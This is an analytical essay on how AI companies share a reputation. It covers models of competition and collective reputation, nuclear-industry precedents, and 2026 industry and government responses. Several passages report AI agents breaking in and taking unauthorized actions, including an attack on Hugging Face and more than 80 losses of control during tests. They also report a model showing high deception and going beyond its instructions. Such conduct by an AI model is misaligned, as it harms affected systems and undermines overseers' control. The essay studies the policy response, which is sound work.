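The five companies share a reputation, but so far they have not competed for customers. Competition makes waiting less attractive. Pindyck's widget firm gained $300 by building its factory at once and $386 by waiting a year. With a 23% chance that a competitor builds first and takes the whole market, waiting is worth only about $297, so the firm should build now. In models with many competing firms, each invests almost as soon as the investment covers its cost, instead of waiting for the wide margin the classic rule requires.

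Competition can also turn the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies that launch first take 5% of the later earnings of each company that runs a pilot, and share the gain equally. At a φ of 1, a company that launches alone would expect about $95 million, more than the $87.3 million from joining its rivals in a pilot. Launching becomes the better choice whatever the others do, so every company launches and each expects $42.8 million.

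Competition sometimes slows deployment instead. If later entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, each company may wait too long for another to go first, much as patients wait for others to try a new operation. Companies have less reason to wait when they share a reputation, because a rival's first mistake hurts them too.

### How newcomers inherit a bad name

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) explains how a group can keep a bad reputation long after the members who earned it have left. His main example is corruption. The model, also set out in a working paper (Tirole, 1993), has three types of member. Some always behave honestly, some never do, and opportunists behave honestly only if it pays. Customers sometimes discover that a member has cheated, but they cannot tell a newcomer from an older member whose cheating nobody noticed.

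For AI agents, cheating could mean selling an agent without testing it properly. Suppose that a share α = 40% of companies always test, β = 10% never do, and γ = 50% are opportunists. A share λ = 90% of companies survive each year and newcomers replace the rest. Customers discover past cheating with probability x = 50%. A customer who lets an agent act unchecked gains 1 if the company tested it and loses 5 if it didn't, so she needs to be at least 83% sure that it did. In normal times she is 94% sure of a company with no known cheating. (The numbers are invented.)

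Then for one year cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it. Having damaged their own records, they have less reason to behave well afterwards, and they keep cheating. Even if every opportunist who arrives later is honest, a customer's confidence in a company with no known cheating t years later is only

p(t) = [α + γ(1 − λᵗ)] / [α + γ(1 − λᵗ) + β(1 − λx) + γ(1 − x)λᵗ].

This is 62% after one year, and it doesn't pass 83% until the tenth.

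Suppose customers' trust is worth 1 a year to a company, skipping tests saves 0.3 a year, and companies discount next year's money by 5%. Before the bad year, testing was profitable. Now a newcomer that tested would give up 0.3 a year for nine years before any customer trusted it, so opportunistic newcomers skip tests too. That leaves the next year's newcomers in the same position, and trust never returns. A crackdown that forced everyone to test for a year or two would fail, because the remaining wait would still be too long.

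Tirole presents the result as an example and does not prove that bad reputations always outlast good ones. The group members in his example also choose to cheat, whereas a careful company can release a flawed agent through bad luck. But the example shows why a well-run start-up might find customers unwilling to trust its agent and conclude that careful testing isn't worthwhile.

### Making rivals' caution believable

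American nuclear operators had a shared reputation to protect after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect every plant about every two years. INPO shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives but not the public, and the industry's mutual insurer charges plants with poor ratings more. In 1987 the government shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO criticised the owner's management to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

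The average American reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum output in 1980 and has produced about 90% since the early 2000s, with no accident as serious as Three Mile Island. INPO contributed to this improvement, but so did stricter government rules and operators' growing experience. INPO's inspections also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Better operation did not revive the industry, and American companies ordered almost no new reactors for nearly thirty years after Three Mile Island.

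INPO works much like one version of Tirole's model, in which customers see only the group's record but the group can identify and exclude its bad members. AI companies would find it harder to set up a similar group because they compete directly and guard their methods. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant.

Liability can also make careless launches less attractive. If φ is 1 and a public failure costs the responsible company at least $12 million in damages, each of the five retailers would run a pilot whatever the others did, because launching gains it at most $2 million over a pilot and raises its chance of failing by 17.1 percentage points. If φ is 0.4, the damages would have to be about $36 million. Ordinary lawsuits are unlikely to produce such sums, since ten thousand wrong refunds of $20 come to only $200,000, and rivals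 usually can't sue for the trust they lost. American nuclear law deals with the shared risk more directly. If an accident at any plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

Incident reporting helps customers distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but companies with a shared reputation have a reason to keep quiet and hope that their rivals do too. American aviation partly avoids this conflict. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. Better information may still not be enough to prevent lasting distrust. In the example based on Tirole's model, such distrust remains possible unless customers discover past cheating more than about 96% of the time.

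Reporting is especially useful when companies share a flaw. If all five retailers use the same model, with the same hidden flaw, one could run a pilot for everyone. At a φ of 1, the other four would each expect about $97 million by waiting a year for its results, compared with $90 million if all five launched at once.

A legally required test programme would solve the coordination problem, because each company would know its rivals had to run a pilot too. In the United States, testing has so far been voluntary. According to AISN's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. This early access may reveal dangerous abilities in a model, but it won't show how a particular retailer's refund agent deals with fraudsters.

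### What AI companies did in 2026

AI developers have described their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

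The two leading developers then took different positions on pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some higher-risk training, for several weeks after its agents' break-ins, and that most of it had resumed. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

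Rivals have reason to doubt a voluntary promise that a company can revise. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

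- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

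The first step matters most for a coordination problem because it lets rivals check each other's promises. Elon Musk publicly agreed with the essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing development, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is good evidence that at least one company's test can stop a release, even in a race.

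Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had delayed its next models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detection software, and was moving more than 100 people to safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had caused the delay.

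In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that such examples will start a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The race depends on people being able to tell companies apart. If people judge all companies alike, a company's only gain from being more careful than its rivals is the damage it avoids.

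Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Shares can rise for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish companies for caution.

### Slower releases and slower research

A company that holds back a release slows deployment but can keep using the model in its own research, while a company that delays training slows development but leaves customers using its existing agents.

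| Decision | Slows deployment? | Slows development? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Later, perhaps | A little |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | No | Yes, somewhat |
| The retailer runs a pilot | Yes | No |

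The pretraining delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little, even though it sounds like the largest step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median forecast of only 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, mainly because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

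A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Amodei proposes a legal speed limit that would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it lasted, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Companies would lose little time because they could keep using their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

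In his first essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even over the six further generations of models that he supposes, it would add up to only 84 days. But a delay can prevent a public failure without slowing capabilities much. Anthropic plans to use its six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and how much the delay helps public trust depends on how well it does that.

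A fixed waiting period is also cruder than the adaptive speed limits described earlier, which regulators would raise or hold depending on the evidence. Amodei's proposal is partly adaptive, since it would let an expert agency lengthen the wait substantially.

None of this replaces a pilot for the retailer, because the agent it already has can still refund the wrong customers while Anthropic waits to train the next model.

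### What governments did

Bloomberg's sources say the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins and could open them in December 2026 or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the European AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers break-ins during tests. If they are right, Europe can regulate deployment more easily than testing, when these failures occurred.

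California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He claims, among other things, that the company created a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with rights a community shares. He wants a court to order changes, civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

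OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company that has failed has an interest in describing the failure as industry-wide. Still, penalizing one company would give every AI company a stronger reason to be careful, if they expected the same treatment.

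Lawsuits come after the damage, and the harm at issue in court may be much smaller than the loss of trust. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the second essay argues that AI companies should face both liability and regulation, and that obeying the regulations should not protect them from liability. It also argues that any federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. States could then try different rules, but companies would have to follow several sets of them at once.

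### The case against common limits

The most common objection is that foreign rivals will not slow down. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the United States should pause at once and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects making AI safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

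The objection is much weaker for refund agents. A retailer abroad that launches too early gains no military advantage, and it may not compete for the same customers. In the five-company example, one company that nobody can control does not give the other four a good reason to launch. Each of the four still gets $72.1 million by running a pilot, compared with $68.6 million if it is the only one of the four to launch instead.

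Some critics think that even one developer could usefully pause. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that Anthropic's case against pausing alone ignores many of the possible effects of its pause. The five-company example only partly supports this view, because one company's commitment is not quite enough to change the others' choices. A real industry could need more or fewer companies to commit, and nobody knows how many.

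Common limits also withhold benefits from everyone. If φ is only 0.08, a rule that makes all five retailers run pilots costs each of them about $4.7 million, and their customers wait longer for quick refunds. Slower AI development could do far more harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

Established companies can gain from rules that keep newcomers out. If a test programme costs $5 million, a retailer that expects to earn $100 million afterwards would spend 5% of that on testing, while a start-up that expects to earn $10 million would spend half. An agreement among rivals to slow down can also work like a cartel. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it, and its second essay appeared less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but legislators should ask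 who would pay for each one. They could reduce the burden by exempting small deployments with low limits, such as agents that pay refunds of up to $50.

### Whether AI companies really share a reputation

The case for common rules depends on how far the damage from one company's failure spreads, which has varied across past technologies. Parents accepted other companies' polio vaccine after Cutter's failure, and regulators treated Waymo separately from Cruise, but Chernobyl hurt Western nuclear companies.

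Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that most people treat AI as a single thing and will not learn to tell AI companies apart. The essay gives no sources for its figures, so it is weak evidence. VentureBeat's surveys are more useful. After the Hugging Face attack, companies became more cautious about agents, yet more of them used OpenAI's testing tools, so they don't seem to have singled out OpenAI. But the two surveys had different respondents, and a company might buy such tools because it had become more worried about agents.

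Leaders of AI companies have said they share the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had been its own. His company, Anthropic, could have gained by insisting it was different, which makes his statement somewhat more credible, though Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents itself.

In the five-company example, suppose a failure does each of the other companies a fraction s of the damage it does the company responsible. When φ is 1, everyone launching is a stable outcome only if s is above about 80%. Below that, each company has enough of its own reputation at stake to run a pilot whatever its rivals do. When φ is 0.4, each company prefers to launch, and a rule requiring pilots makes the group better off only if s is above about 15%. Common rules can therefore be worthwhile even if customers distinguish fairly well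 between companies.

Nobody has measured s for AI agents. The summer of 2026 was a poor time to measure it because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first break-ins nine days apart, which gave customers little time to react to one company's failure alone. A failure at a single company would be a better test if its rivals published weekly figures on how much customers used and supervised their agents. The next time another shop's agent fails publicly, the retailer can collect its own evidence by checking whether more of its customers ask for a person that week.
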